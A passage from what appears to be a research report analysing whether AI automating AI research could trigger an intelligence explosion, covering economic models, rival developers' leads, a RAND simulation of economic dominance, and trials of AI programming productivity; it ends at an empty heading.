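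This ceiling depends heavily on whether researchers can do more of one task to make up for less of another. Tadepalli's formula allows for some substitution, and on his central assumption, automating 90 per cent of tasks raises the ceiling to about 370 times with unlimited computing. In his model, progress can accelerate indefinitely even though AI never does all the research, if the share left to people keeps shrinking fast enough.

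Tadepalli objects to simpler models in which enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. These models imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, running more copies of a mediocre AI won't make up for its lack of judgement.

Automated researchers need chips to run on, and the computing power used to run them is called inference compute. If AI learns to do more tasks but needs as much computing power for each one, the developer has to spread the same chips over more work. Automating a larger share of tasks therefore doesn't help for long unless efficiency also improves. Better efficiency lets the same chips run more automated researchers, much as population growth increases the number of human ones. Tadepalli's analysis requires both the share of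 automated tasks and efficiency to improve fast enough for AI research to speed itself up, and finds that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck.

The number of automated researchers can also be misleading. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading system could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But they acknowledged that the first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of processing to match one second of an expert's thinking. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

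**Data.** Some skills may require training examples that better algorithms can't replace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered text and better practice problems. They also cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data, in which case data would not run short. Developers seem able to gain from filtering text only once, but AI could help create practice problems, so any shortage might ease as AI improves.

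The gains from improving a single component are limited. Suppose training has two stages that each use 50 units of computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Cutting that stage's computing a hundredfold reduces the total from 100 units to 50.5, and eliminating the stage would save only another half unit. Some components also have natural limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates while AI works through the parts it is good at and then stalls on the rest.

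**Training compute.** Some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs. If all of them were like this, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could keep discovering better algorithms and gain nothing from them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to do large runs. A developer with no new chips would have reason to look for algorithms that work at small scale, as university laboratories already do.

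Holding the stock of chips fixed is a simplification. Better AI brings in revenue, which buys chips and data, so a successful developer also has an economic feedback loop. This loop is slower because chips and data centres take time to build, but it can ease several of these shortages at once.

### The dispute over experiments

The sharpest disagreement is about experiments. Developers test ideas by training AI systems, which takes a lot of chips. If a fixed stock of chips limits the number of tests, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

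*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) argues that the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing by choosing experiments more carefully, and a software-only explosion is possible if ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, adding researchers without more computing eventually achieves almost nothing. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that a constant human staff could already set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

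They estimated the elasticity from how four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between computing and researchers from 2014 to 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the developers bought far more of it per employee. The simplest reading gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make computing and researchers good substitutes.

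But AI systems also grew enormously over those years. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading systems, the price of one experiment rose faster than pay did. Developers still kept paying for experiments instead of replacing them with staff. Under this assumption, the estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no improvement.

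Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, each of one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research computing to training computing only for OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing on research as on training. A constant error in that ratio would not matter, but they warn that a ratio that changed over time could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development computing and final training runs took 10 per cent. The two figures may not count the same things, but outsiders clearly know very little about this ratio.

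Eth and Davidson's best reply to the bottleneck is that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, the number of worthwhile experiments stays the same if better algorithms also make the leading systems effectively larger and experiments have to keep up with them.

The main question is how well small experiments predict the behavior of large systems. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, the same chips allow a thousand tests instead of one. A fixed advantage of this kind speeds up research but does not change the threshold for an explosion. AI would escape the bottleneck if it got steadily better at predicting large results from small tests, but the historical data cannot show whether it will.

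### The delay in each development cycle

New ideas do not help research until a developer has tested them, trained a system with them and put it to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay in a model of a single developer. He describes the feedback with a reproduction number, much like the number epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. It is

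*R* = *χa*/*σ*

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, *χ* is the fraction of that increase that survives testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose a gain would raise productivity by 30 per cent, half of that survives, and the same gain makes further progress 10 per cent harder. Then *R* is 0.5 × 30/10, or 1.5, and the extra capability grows from one cycle to the next. If progress became 20 per cent harder instead, *R* would be 0.75 and the extra capability would shrink with each cycle.

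Hiring more people or buying more chips does not necessarily change *R*, since it can speed up the gains and the exhaustion of easy ideas equally. Very fast progress therefore does not prove that AI is amplifying itself. A developer could also cross the threshold without noticing, because the amplification is very slow at first.

Because of the delay, the extra capability cannot grow faster than *R*-fold in each cycle, however many researchers and chips a developer has. The limit on the growth rate is the natural logarithm of *R* divided by the length of the delay. With *R* at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the extra capability takes at least ten months to double. Eth and Davidson's example of doublings that take only days would therefore need the development cycle to shrink as well. They recognise this obstacle and expect better algorithms to shorten training, although that would not shorten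 the delays in checking and deployment.

Burtsev also finds that amplification can be temporary. In his model, each research approach has a limit, and improvements get much harder to find near it, so *R* must fall below 1 before the developer reaches the limit. A new approach could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

He ran several scenarios with a six-month delay, varying only *a*. He placed artificial general intelligence (AI about as able as people across a wide range of work) halfway to the limit, and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. The table adds the highest value *R* reaches, calculated from his formula.

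| Scenario | *a* | Highest *R* | Years to general intelligence | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Weak feedback | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Just above the threshold | 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Strong | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Comparing the rows is more informative than reading the dates, which are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts, and nobody has measured *a*. Weak feedback that never amplifies itself still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the third scenario, *R* is above 1 only briefly and falls back well before general intelligence, but the developer stays far ahead of where it would have been.

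Stronger feedback shortens the later stage much more than the earlier one. Someone hoping to install defences after general intelligence arrives would have decades with weak feedback but less than six months in the last scenario.

### Narrow and broad capability

Algorithms could also improve faster and faster while the AI gained little ability outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. For algorithmic progress to sustain its own acceleration, only narrow capability has to feed back into algorithm research.

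Broad capability accelerates only if it keeps responding to better algorithms. An extra term, added to the total elasticity *E*, measures how that response changes as efficiency rises. If *E* is 1.3 but each doubling of efficiency cuts the response by about 30 per cent, the extra term is −0.5 and the sum is 0.8. Because *E* is above 1 but the sum is below 1, algorithmic progress speeds up while growth in broad capability slows down.

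Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is the more likely of the two in the near term. They expect it in tasks where answers are easy to check, such as writing software, playing games and much of mathematics. A lead in these tasks would be hard to turn into general military or economic dominance. It could still matter for defending computer systems, and would help attackers too, because finding and repairing software flaws is closer to these tasks than making vaccines or running a hospital is.

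Experts disagree about how far skill at AI research would carry over to other fields. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 meeting that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Some participants found it self-evident that AI good enough to automate AI research would succeed at many other things, while others expected developers to need costly data for each new field.

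The disagreement depends partly on how much AI can learn from a few examples, and partly on whether a field requires slow trial and error in the physical world. If AI needed a lot of data and many trials, large effects outside a company would come some time after automation inside it. Toner and colleagues suggest that governments and others could use this delay to respond. A leader would also have to wait for the tools for most kinds of defence.

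### What evidence could settle it

The workshop participants mostly fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting a slower rise and an early plateau. They often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- **Explosion:** AI does more and more of the research, and the boost to productivity grows from 20 per cent to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.
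- **Fizzle:** automation advances in the same way, but research yields too little to keep the improvements compounding.
- **Amdahl's law:** some tasks stay with people and hold back everything else. The name comes from a rule about computer performance.
- **Expanding pie:** people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so they remain central even if progress is fast.

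In the explosion scenario, the model's *E* stays above 1 for a long time, but in the fizzle it is too low for an explosion no matter how much of the work AI does. Human judgement is the bottleneck in the Amdahl's law scenario. The expanding pie scenario is harder to fit into any of these models because their lists of research tasks do not grow.

Toner and colleagues concluded that evidence may be unable to settle the dispute in advance, because each camp can explain away what the other sees as a refutation. Someone who expects slow progress may point to a task that AI does badly, and an opponent can reply that the cause is poor software tools, which developers will soon fix. Someone who expects fast progress may point to the growing share of automated tasks, and an opponent can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, and that automating them only brings the next bottleneck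 closer. Neither side can test that last reply in advance, because a bottleneck looks the same as no bottleneck until it starts to slow progress.

This does not mean the participants thought evidence was useless. They ranked the following among the most valuable things to track:

- how well AI handles long tasks, messy tasks with unclear goals, and new information that it has to learn as it goes;
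- the size and difficulty of the work that companies hand over to AI;
- the measured pace of improvement in AI training methods;
- what researchers inside the companies say about their own work.

Toner and colleagues also rank research skills as a ladder: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting strategy. They knew of no tests for the top two rungs, and warned that signs of progress there might appear only shortly before full automation. The time AI takes to climb each rung might give earlier warning. To inform the dispute over broad capability, they recommend measuring whether AI is getting better at learning from few examples and whether training in simulations works in the real world.

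Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct test of the bottleneck on experiments. A company could give its teams random amounts of staff and computing and compare the results. Because this would be expensive, they suggest asking managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. If doubling only the researchers would achieve almost nothing, that would support the bottleneck, while a large gain would support Eth and Davidson's view, at least for the amounts of staff and computing that companies use now. The answer could change if AI multiplied the research workforce by a thousand.

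## Theory and simulation: when faster research widens a lead over a rival

If AI speeds up the leader's research, it will probably speed up the follower's too, once the follower has equally good AI. Whether the lead grows then depends on how the two developers differ. In the simplest case, the follower has the same staff, chips and methods as the leader but started six months later.

This report's model of the pair uses the total elasticity *E* from Cunningham and colleagues, but the second developer and the results below are not theirs.

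### A follower on the same path

Let *A* again be algorithmic efficiency, which stands in for capability here, and let *c* be a constant that reflects a developer's staff and chips. Each developer's efficiency rises at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^*E*

Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *g* = *c* × *A*^(*E*−1).

The date does not appear on the right-hand side, so a developer's pace depends only on the level it has reached. The follower therefore advances from each level at the same pace as the leader did, and reaches every level six months later. This is true for any value of *E*, so even an intelligence explosion would leave the lead in time at six months.

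The lead in capability always equals the leader's improvement over the previous six months, so it shrinks if growth is slowing (*E* below 1), stays the same if growth is steady (*E* equal to 1) and widens if growth is accelerating (*E* above 1).

For a realistic starting pace, the research organisation Forethought estimated in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the computing needed to train a model to a given level was falling roughly threefold a year. A threefold improvement per year is a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. If the leader starts at that rate, its efficiency after *t* years, relative to its starting level, is

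[1 + (1 − *E*) × 1.10*t*]^(1/(1−*E*))

or 3^*t* when *E* is exactly 1. The follower's efficiency is the same expression with *t* − 0.5 in place of *t*.

| Total elasticity | Capability ratio at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Lead in time throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 6 months |
| 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 6 months |

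In the bottom row, after three years the leader is 217 times as efficient as when it started and the follower 54 times. The projection can't be extended much further, because the formula gives infinite efficiency after about four and a half years. The ratio between leader and follower may also overstate the difference in what the two systems can do. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by only 0.5 per cent, a fourfold gap in efficiency is a twofold gap in capability.

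Compounding therefore increases the work the leader can do each month without giving it more months. Suppose the leader reaches some dangerous capability at the three-year mark and knows the follower will have it six months later. Assume also that the leader keeps improving, and that the number of automated workers its chips can run rises in step with efficiency. If *E* is 0.5, those six months contain as much automated work as 6.6 months at the pace of their first day. If *E* is 1, they contain 8 months' worth, and if *E* is 1.2, more than 17. The extra work is a real advantage for a task such as finding and repairing flaws in software, but it helps much less with replacing the control equipment in a waterworks, where the engineers still have six months.

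The extra capability may also be short-lived. Suppose that *E* is 1.2 for the leader's first three years and then falls to 0.5, perhaps because the easy improvements have run out, and that the follower's *E* falls in the same way when it reaches the same point. The leader then slows down while the follower is still accelerating. The ratio falls from 4.0 to 3.3 within six months and to about 1.3 after three years, so a leader that waited that long to use its advantage would have lost most of it.

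### When the follower can copy

Followers also learn from leaders. The simplest way to include this is to suppose that diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each year, with the gap measured as a logarithm, so that closing half of a fourfold gap leaves a twofold one. Call the rate at which it closes *d*, and the logarithm of the capability ratio *G*. For small gaps,

d*G*/d*t* ≈ [(*E* − 1) × *g* − *d*] × *G*

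The gap widens only if (*E* − 1) × *g* is greater than *d*. With *E* at 1.2 and *g* at 1.10, the left side is about 0.22 a year. Diffusion at that rate would close about a fifth of a gap in a year and half of it in a little over three years. So if *E* is only slightly above 1, fairly slow copying is enough at first to stop the leader from pulling away.

The threshold, (*E* − 1) × *g*, rises as research accelerates. If *E* stays at 1.2, it reaches about 0.39 after two years and 0.64 after three. With a diffusion rate of 0.4, which removes about a third of the gap each year, the capability ratio falls from 1.7 to a low of 1.5 just after two years and recovers to only about 1.55 after three. Without diffusion, it would be 4.0 after three years.

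Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. In that case, *d* stays roughly constant while *g* rises, and the capability gap widens if the acceleration lasts long enough. If AI tools instead sped up copying as much as research, a gap that was narrowing at first would keep narrowing.

But diffusion always shortens the leader's lead in time. For a small gap, that lead is roughly *G*/*g*, the size of the gap divided by the follower's speed of progress. Compounding makes *G* grow by an extra (*E* − 1) × *g* a year, but it makes *g* grow at the same rate, so the two effects cancel and the lead in time shrinks at the rate *d*, whatever *E* is. In the example with a diffusion rate of 0.4, the follower is less than two months behind after three years, even though the capability ratio has hardly changed.

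A government that needed six months to protect its hospitals would have lost two-thirds of its time, even though the lead would seem to be holding up well if judged only by comparing the two developers' systems on the same date.

### When a whole field speeds up

In practice the leader also learns from its followers, through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs. Burtsev extends his single-developer model to cover this by giving each developer its own internal reproduction number and another for every rival it learns from. He proves that the field as a whole can amplify its gains even if no developer could do so alone.

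For example, suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each turns a gain at the other into a gain of its own at a rate of 0.5. One of them makes a discovery worth 100 units. Without exchange, that laboratory would gain 70 units in the next cycle and 49 in the one after, and the effect would die out. With exchange, the first laboratory gains 70 units in the next cycle and the second gains 50, for a total of 120. In the cycle after that, they gain 74 and 70, for a total of 144. The field's total gain now grows each cycle, although each laboratory's internal number is still 0.7.

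The same exchange shrinks the discoverer's lead over the other laboratory from 100 units to 20 and then to 4. In this example, feedback between developers makes AI progress accelerate and the lead disappear.

Burtsev simulated three networks of developers. In the closed one, laboratories share little and the leading laboratory starts with an internal reproduction number of exactly 1. In the open one, every member's number is below 1, but members learn a great deal from each other. In the third, rival blocs spend more on research but share less, and more slowly, and their links raise the reproduction number of the whole network to about 1.15. In the table, research effort is relative to his single-developer case, and the delay is the time an improvement takes to speed up research.

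| Network | Research effort | Delay (years) | Years to general intelligence | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single developer, just above the threshold | 1.0 | 0.5 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

The open network reaches superintelligence about four years before the closed one, despite less effort, a longer delay and weaker feedback inside each member than in the leading closed laboratory. All three should slow it down, so the exchange must account for its speed. The rival blocs are harder to interpret because their greater effort should speed them up while their longer delay should slow them down.

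These are the times when the first member of each network arrives. They do not show how far behind the others are, although Burtsev reports that the closed laboratories drift apart as differences in their internal feedback add up. For defence, the last column may matter more than the lead. In this model, the time between general intelligence and superintelligence is six years with closed laboratories and less than three with open exchange, so less sharing gives everyone more time, including the followers.

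### What adds months

The lead in time grows only if the leader moves along the path faster than the follower does. One way to do this is to have more chips. Suppose the leader of the two developers has twice as much computing for research, and that this raises its pace by 26 per cent at every level. That figure follows from an elasticity of one-third (2^(1/3) is 1.26), which is assumed rather than estimated. Each year the leader then covers ground that takes the follower 1.26 years, so the lead grows by about three months a year. After three years, the original six-month lead has grown to a little over fifteen months.

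*E* has no effect on this result. The lead would grow by the same three months a year even if AI gave researchers no help, so a lead in time that keeps growing is not evidence that AI is improving itself. The leader may just be able to afford more chips. Diffusion limits this growth too. At a diffusion rate of 0.4, the lead in time levels off at about 0.26/0.4 of a year, or eight months.

The effect of extra chips depends heavily on the dispute over experiments. If researchers can make up for scarce computing, extra chips add little speed. If experiments are the bottleneck, as Whitfill and Wu think possible, extra chips add much more. With an elasticity of 0.8 instead of one-third, doubling computing would add almost nine months a year to the lead. The same bottleneck would make a software-only explosion less likely.

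The leader can also use its computing advantage directly, without any compounding. If it has twice the follower's computing, it can put half into defensive work and match the follower's research effort with the rest. Leaving diffusion aside, it would then keep its six-month lead for as long as the ratio of computing lasts, with a large stock of chips devoted to defence throughout.

Governments could try to create such an advantage by merging their companies' AI projects. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers this for the United States and its allies. Pooling computing should speed up the merged project, and a bigger lead would let it slow down at a critical moment without falling behind. But the note lists several effects that could cancel the gain. China might pool its own computing in response, perhaps more efficiently. A single project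 would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer competing teams could mean less innovation. China might also try harder to steal the models or to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

The first of these would leave the leader with a shorter lead than it had before its merger. If merging makes the leader and the rival each 26 per cent faster, the lead falls from six months to 4.8 months, because the follower covers the same distance more quickly. Forethought concludes that the effect of centralising on the race is unclear, and that centralising is probably bad overall because it concentrates power.

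**Reinvestment.** In all these cases the leader's computing advantage is an input to the model. It could also come from the lead itself, since better AI brings in more money to spend on chips. The lead in months would then compound as well.

Suppose that each month of lead brings in enough extra income to make the leader's research another 1 per cent faster than the follower's. A ten-month lead then makes the leader 10 per cent faster, which adds one month to the lead over the next ten months. Without diffusion, the lead grows by roughly 12 per cent a year. If diffusion removes more than that each year, the lead shrinks. *E* again makes no difference for small leads. The result depends on how much income a lead brings in, how much of it goes into chips, whether there are chips to buy, and how quickly the follower copies.

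### A simulation of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study by the economist Tobias Sytsma for RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, simulates two countries or blocs competing after they develop AI that can replace human labour. The simulation combines reinvestment with self-improving AI and diffusion. Sytsma says that a bloc has a decisive economic advantage when feedback in the economy keeps widening its lead and nothing the follower could feasibly do would restore the balance in time. The term refers to the capacity to dominate, whether or not the leader uses it.

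The simulation tracks three interacting gaps between the blocs: how good their AI is, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it.

- Better AI leads to wider use.
- Wider use produces experience and data that improve the AI.
- Higher income pays for more hardware.
- Too little hardware limits how widely a bloc can use its AI.

The gaps in use and hardware also tend to close by themselves as the follower catches up. The gap in quality may close or widen by itself, depending on a number Sytsma calls *λ* (lambda). If *λ* is −0.2, the gap closes at a rate of 0.2 a year, and if it is +0.2, the gap grows at that rate. *λ* corresponds to (*E* − 1) × *g* − *d* in the two-developer model, but Sytsma keeps it constant for the whole simulation.

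Many of these numbers have never been measured, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the simulation 4,000 times. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages widen the gaps. These advantages then fade. Investment responds to the gaps either quickly or slowly. Each of the eight combinations has 500 twenty-year runs. Sytsma counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for all twenty years. At that ratio, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would invest ten times the follower's entire income every year.

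| Head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold income gap, fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In total, 2,024 of the 4,000 runs reached the 100-fold gap. For each combination, the blocs were converging in another 20 to 24 per cent of runs. In the rest, the gap was widening, but so slowly that after twenty years the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent above the follower's.

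In this model, the feedback determines whether a lead lasts. The length of the head start made almost no difference to how many runs converged, but it did determine how far the leader got within twenty years in the other runs.

### Three routes to dominance

Sytsma sorted the 2,024 extreme runs by the feedback that caused them. In 1,942 (96 per cent), *λ* was positive, so the gap in AI quality reinforced itself. Another 80 came from reinvestment in hardware, and two from a flywheel in which use improves the AI and better AI increases use.

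Surprisingly few runs, only two, were flywheel runs, even though the condition for starting the flywheel looks easy to meet. If the gaps in quality and use each close at a rate of 0.2 a year, the flywheel starts when the product of its two feedbacks exceeds 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2). Two feedbacks of 0.25 are enough, and Sytsma drew both from a range of 0 to 1. But as use grows, the leader soon runs out of hardware. After that, it can use more AI only by building more hardware, and reinvestment becomes the main source of the widening gap.

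Widening the gap through reinvestment requires much more of the leader. Suppose the gaps in quality and hardware each close at a rate of 0.2 a year, and the feedback from use to quality is 0.5. By Sytsma's formula for fast investment and scarce hardware, the gap widens only if the feedback from income to hardware is more than about 0.057. On his scale, that means spending roughly an extra 6 per cent of national income on AI infrastructure every year. His range runs from 0.3 per cent, about the share of world output spent on cloud infrastructure in 2025, to 10 per cent, which he compares to wartime mobilisation. Reinvestment can work even if ideas spread, because the leader can stay ahead by owning more of the hardware even when the follower's AI is nearly as good.

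The 96 per cent figure probably understates how much hardware matters. Sytsma put every run with a positive *λ* into the self-improvement group, including those where *λ* was barely above zero and reinvestment may have caused much of the effect. He acknowledges that other feedbacks may also have contributed in this group.

Sytsma's shorter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to the 100-fold gap with self-improving AI, though some runs took only three, and about 14.5 years without it. These figures measure how long the leader takes to become 100 times richer, not how many years ahead it is. The follower may be only a year behind in AI quality for much of that period.

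### Late responses

Sytsma then tested two policies the follower could use in response. In each extreme run, once the leader's income reached five times the follower's, he applied one of the policies for the remaining years. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" limits adoption of the leader's AI in other countries through standards, certification and procurement rules. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented the 100-fold gap by year 20.

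| Policy and strength | Self-improving AI | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

With self-improving AI, even strong denial usually failed, and when it failed it delayed the 100-fold gap by 1.3 years on average. Strong denial prevented the gap in about a quarter of these runs if the follower acted before the leader's income reached five times its own. Denial worked well against the other routes because it weakened several links in the chain at once, but that column is based on only about eighty runs.

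Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-improving AI better than the runs without it. In the latter, strong denial was only slightly less effective after a moderate delay, and at a fivefold gap it prevented about three times as many extreme outcomes as weak denial.

A follower that understands this argument has a strong reason to interfere as early as possible, while the lead is small and before a leader hoping to use its time for defence has protected much. Sytsma models the follower's response as a change in a few numbers, but a real attempt to cut off a leader's chips could provoke retaliation, and the simulation has no allies, third countries or military conflict.

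### What invented parameters can show

A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is possible, and under what conditions. Sytsma's equations show that reinvestment can widen a gap even if AI does not improve itself and followers copy it freely, and Burtsev's show that a field can amplify even if none of its members does. Neither result requires knowing the true parameter values. The direction of an effect can also be fairly secure. In both the two-developer model and Sytsma's simulation, the gap in AI quality reinforces itself only if the feedback is stronger than diffusion, whatever the numbers.

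Half of Sytsma's runs reached a 100-fold income gap, but that share depends on the ranges from which he drew the numbers, above all the range for *λ*, so it isn't the probability of such a gap. He drew *λ* from −0.30 to +0.50, with every value equally likely. About 62 per cent of that range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs must have started with AI quality that feeds on itself. Of those, 1,942, or nearly four-fifths, reached the 100-fold gap, compared with 82 of the other 1,500 or so, about one in twenty.

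Someone who is sure that diffusion outweighs AI's feedback on its own quality should therefore read the result as roughly 5 per cent, and someone sure of the opposite should read it as nearly 80 per cent. Both figures depend on the other ranges. Sytsma found similar results with a threshold of 50 instead of 100 and with other values for capital's share of income and for depreciation, but these checks kept the same range for *λ*.

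To calculate the upper end of that range, Sytsma starts from recent software progress, a doubling about every six months, or a growth rate of 1.4 a year. He assumes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast, which adds three times the original rate. He also assumes that half of software progress counts towards the quality of AI in his model, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after diffusion. The result is 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.53, which he rounds to 0.5.

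The last of those factors is the share of the gain that the leader keeps, which Sytsma set at a quarter for simplicity. If the leader kept a tenth, the upper end would be about 0.21.

His use of the result also has a problem. The calculation gives a fixed amount by which the leader outgrows the follower each year, but the simulation treats that amount as the rate at which the gap compounds. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. At the upper end of the range, the simulation makes the leader pull away too slowly when the gap is smaller than that and too quickly when it is larger. This probably contributes to the 100-fold outcomes.

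Other assumptions also favour the leader. The follower's ability to catch up does not improve as the gap grows, although there is more to copy when the leader is far ahead. Sytsma notes that if it did improve, fewer runs would diverge, and those that did would level off at a large but finite gap. The simulated AI also does what its owners want, so the leader never has to slow down to make its systems safe.

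## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast. No controlled test has produced a number like that, but several show which parts of AI research AI can do and how well it does them compared with people. Nearly all of them concern one part of the feedback loop, how AI helps research, and each covers only a piece of it.

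### Programmers with and without AI

The best-known randomised trial ran from February to June 2025, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The programmers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and had contributed to them for five years on average. They listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each job. When they used AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

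The programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI. They had forecast that it would save them 24 per cent of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Economics specialists had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning specialists 38 per cent.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the result and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this kind of programmer and project. They warned that the result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would fail to help in the same setting. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* about keeping tasks out of the study when they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended tasks, where AI might have saved more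 time.

This problem got much worse in the follow-up, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new programmers took 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

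METR described its data as an unreliable signal. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put some people off. One participant did not finish any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others found it hard to record their hours because they worked on something else while the AI ran.

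Suppose, for example, that AI saves 10 per cent of the time on two-thirds of jobs and 80 per cent on the remaining third, and that all jobs are equally long. The true saving is 33 per cent. If programmers keep the jobs where AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10 per cent.

METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound, and that AI helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and tasks that participants cannot choose. It could also assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, but that would make the most enthusiastic AI users even less likely to join.

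Both trials measure the effect of AI on ordinary programming, which is one input to AI research. Their most durable finding may be that self-reports are unreliable. In 2025 the programmers misjudged the effect by about 39 percentage points and got its direction wrong.

### Faster training code

Tests that a computer can score don't require anyone to work without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a task the company gives each of its new models. The model receives a program that trains a small AI system and tries to shorten its running time, without failing any correctness check that the original version passed. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

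In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the training code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real training speed-up, because the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A leading developer has probably already tuned its most expensive code, so it would have less to gain. The human figure is also hard to use because it measures the time a person would need to reach a modest target, not how far a person could get in a week.

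The comparison between models is more informative because they all faced the same task. More capable models are much better at this kind of engineering, which is part of how capability leads to new improvements. People still chose what to speed up and how to check that the result was correct.

Anthropic also tried a less well-defined problem, asking whether a weaker AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between how well the weak model does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents (AI systems that carry out long series of steps by themselves) closed 97 per cent.

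The agents designed all their own experiments, but they worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models.

### Ten alignment failures

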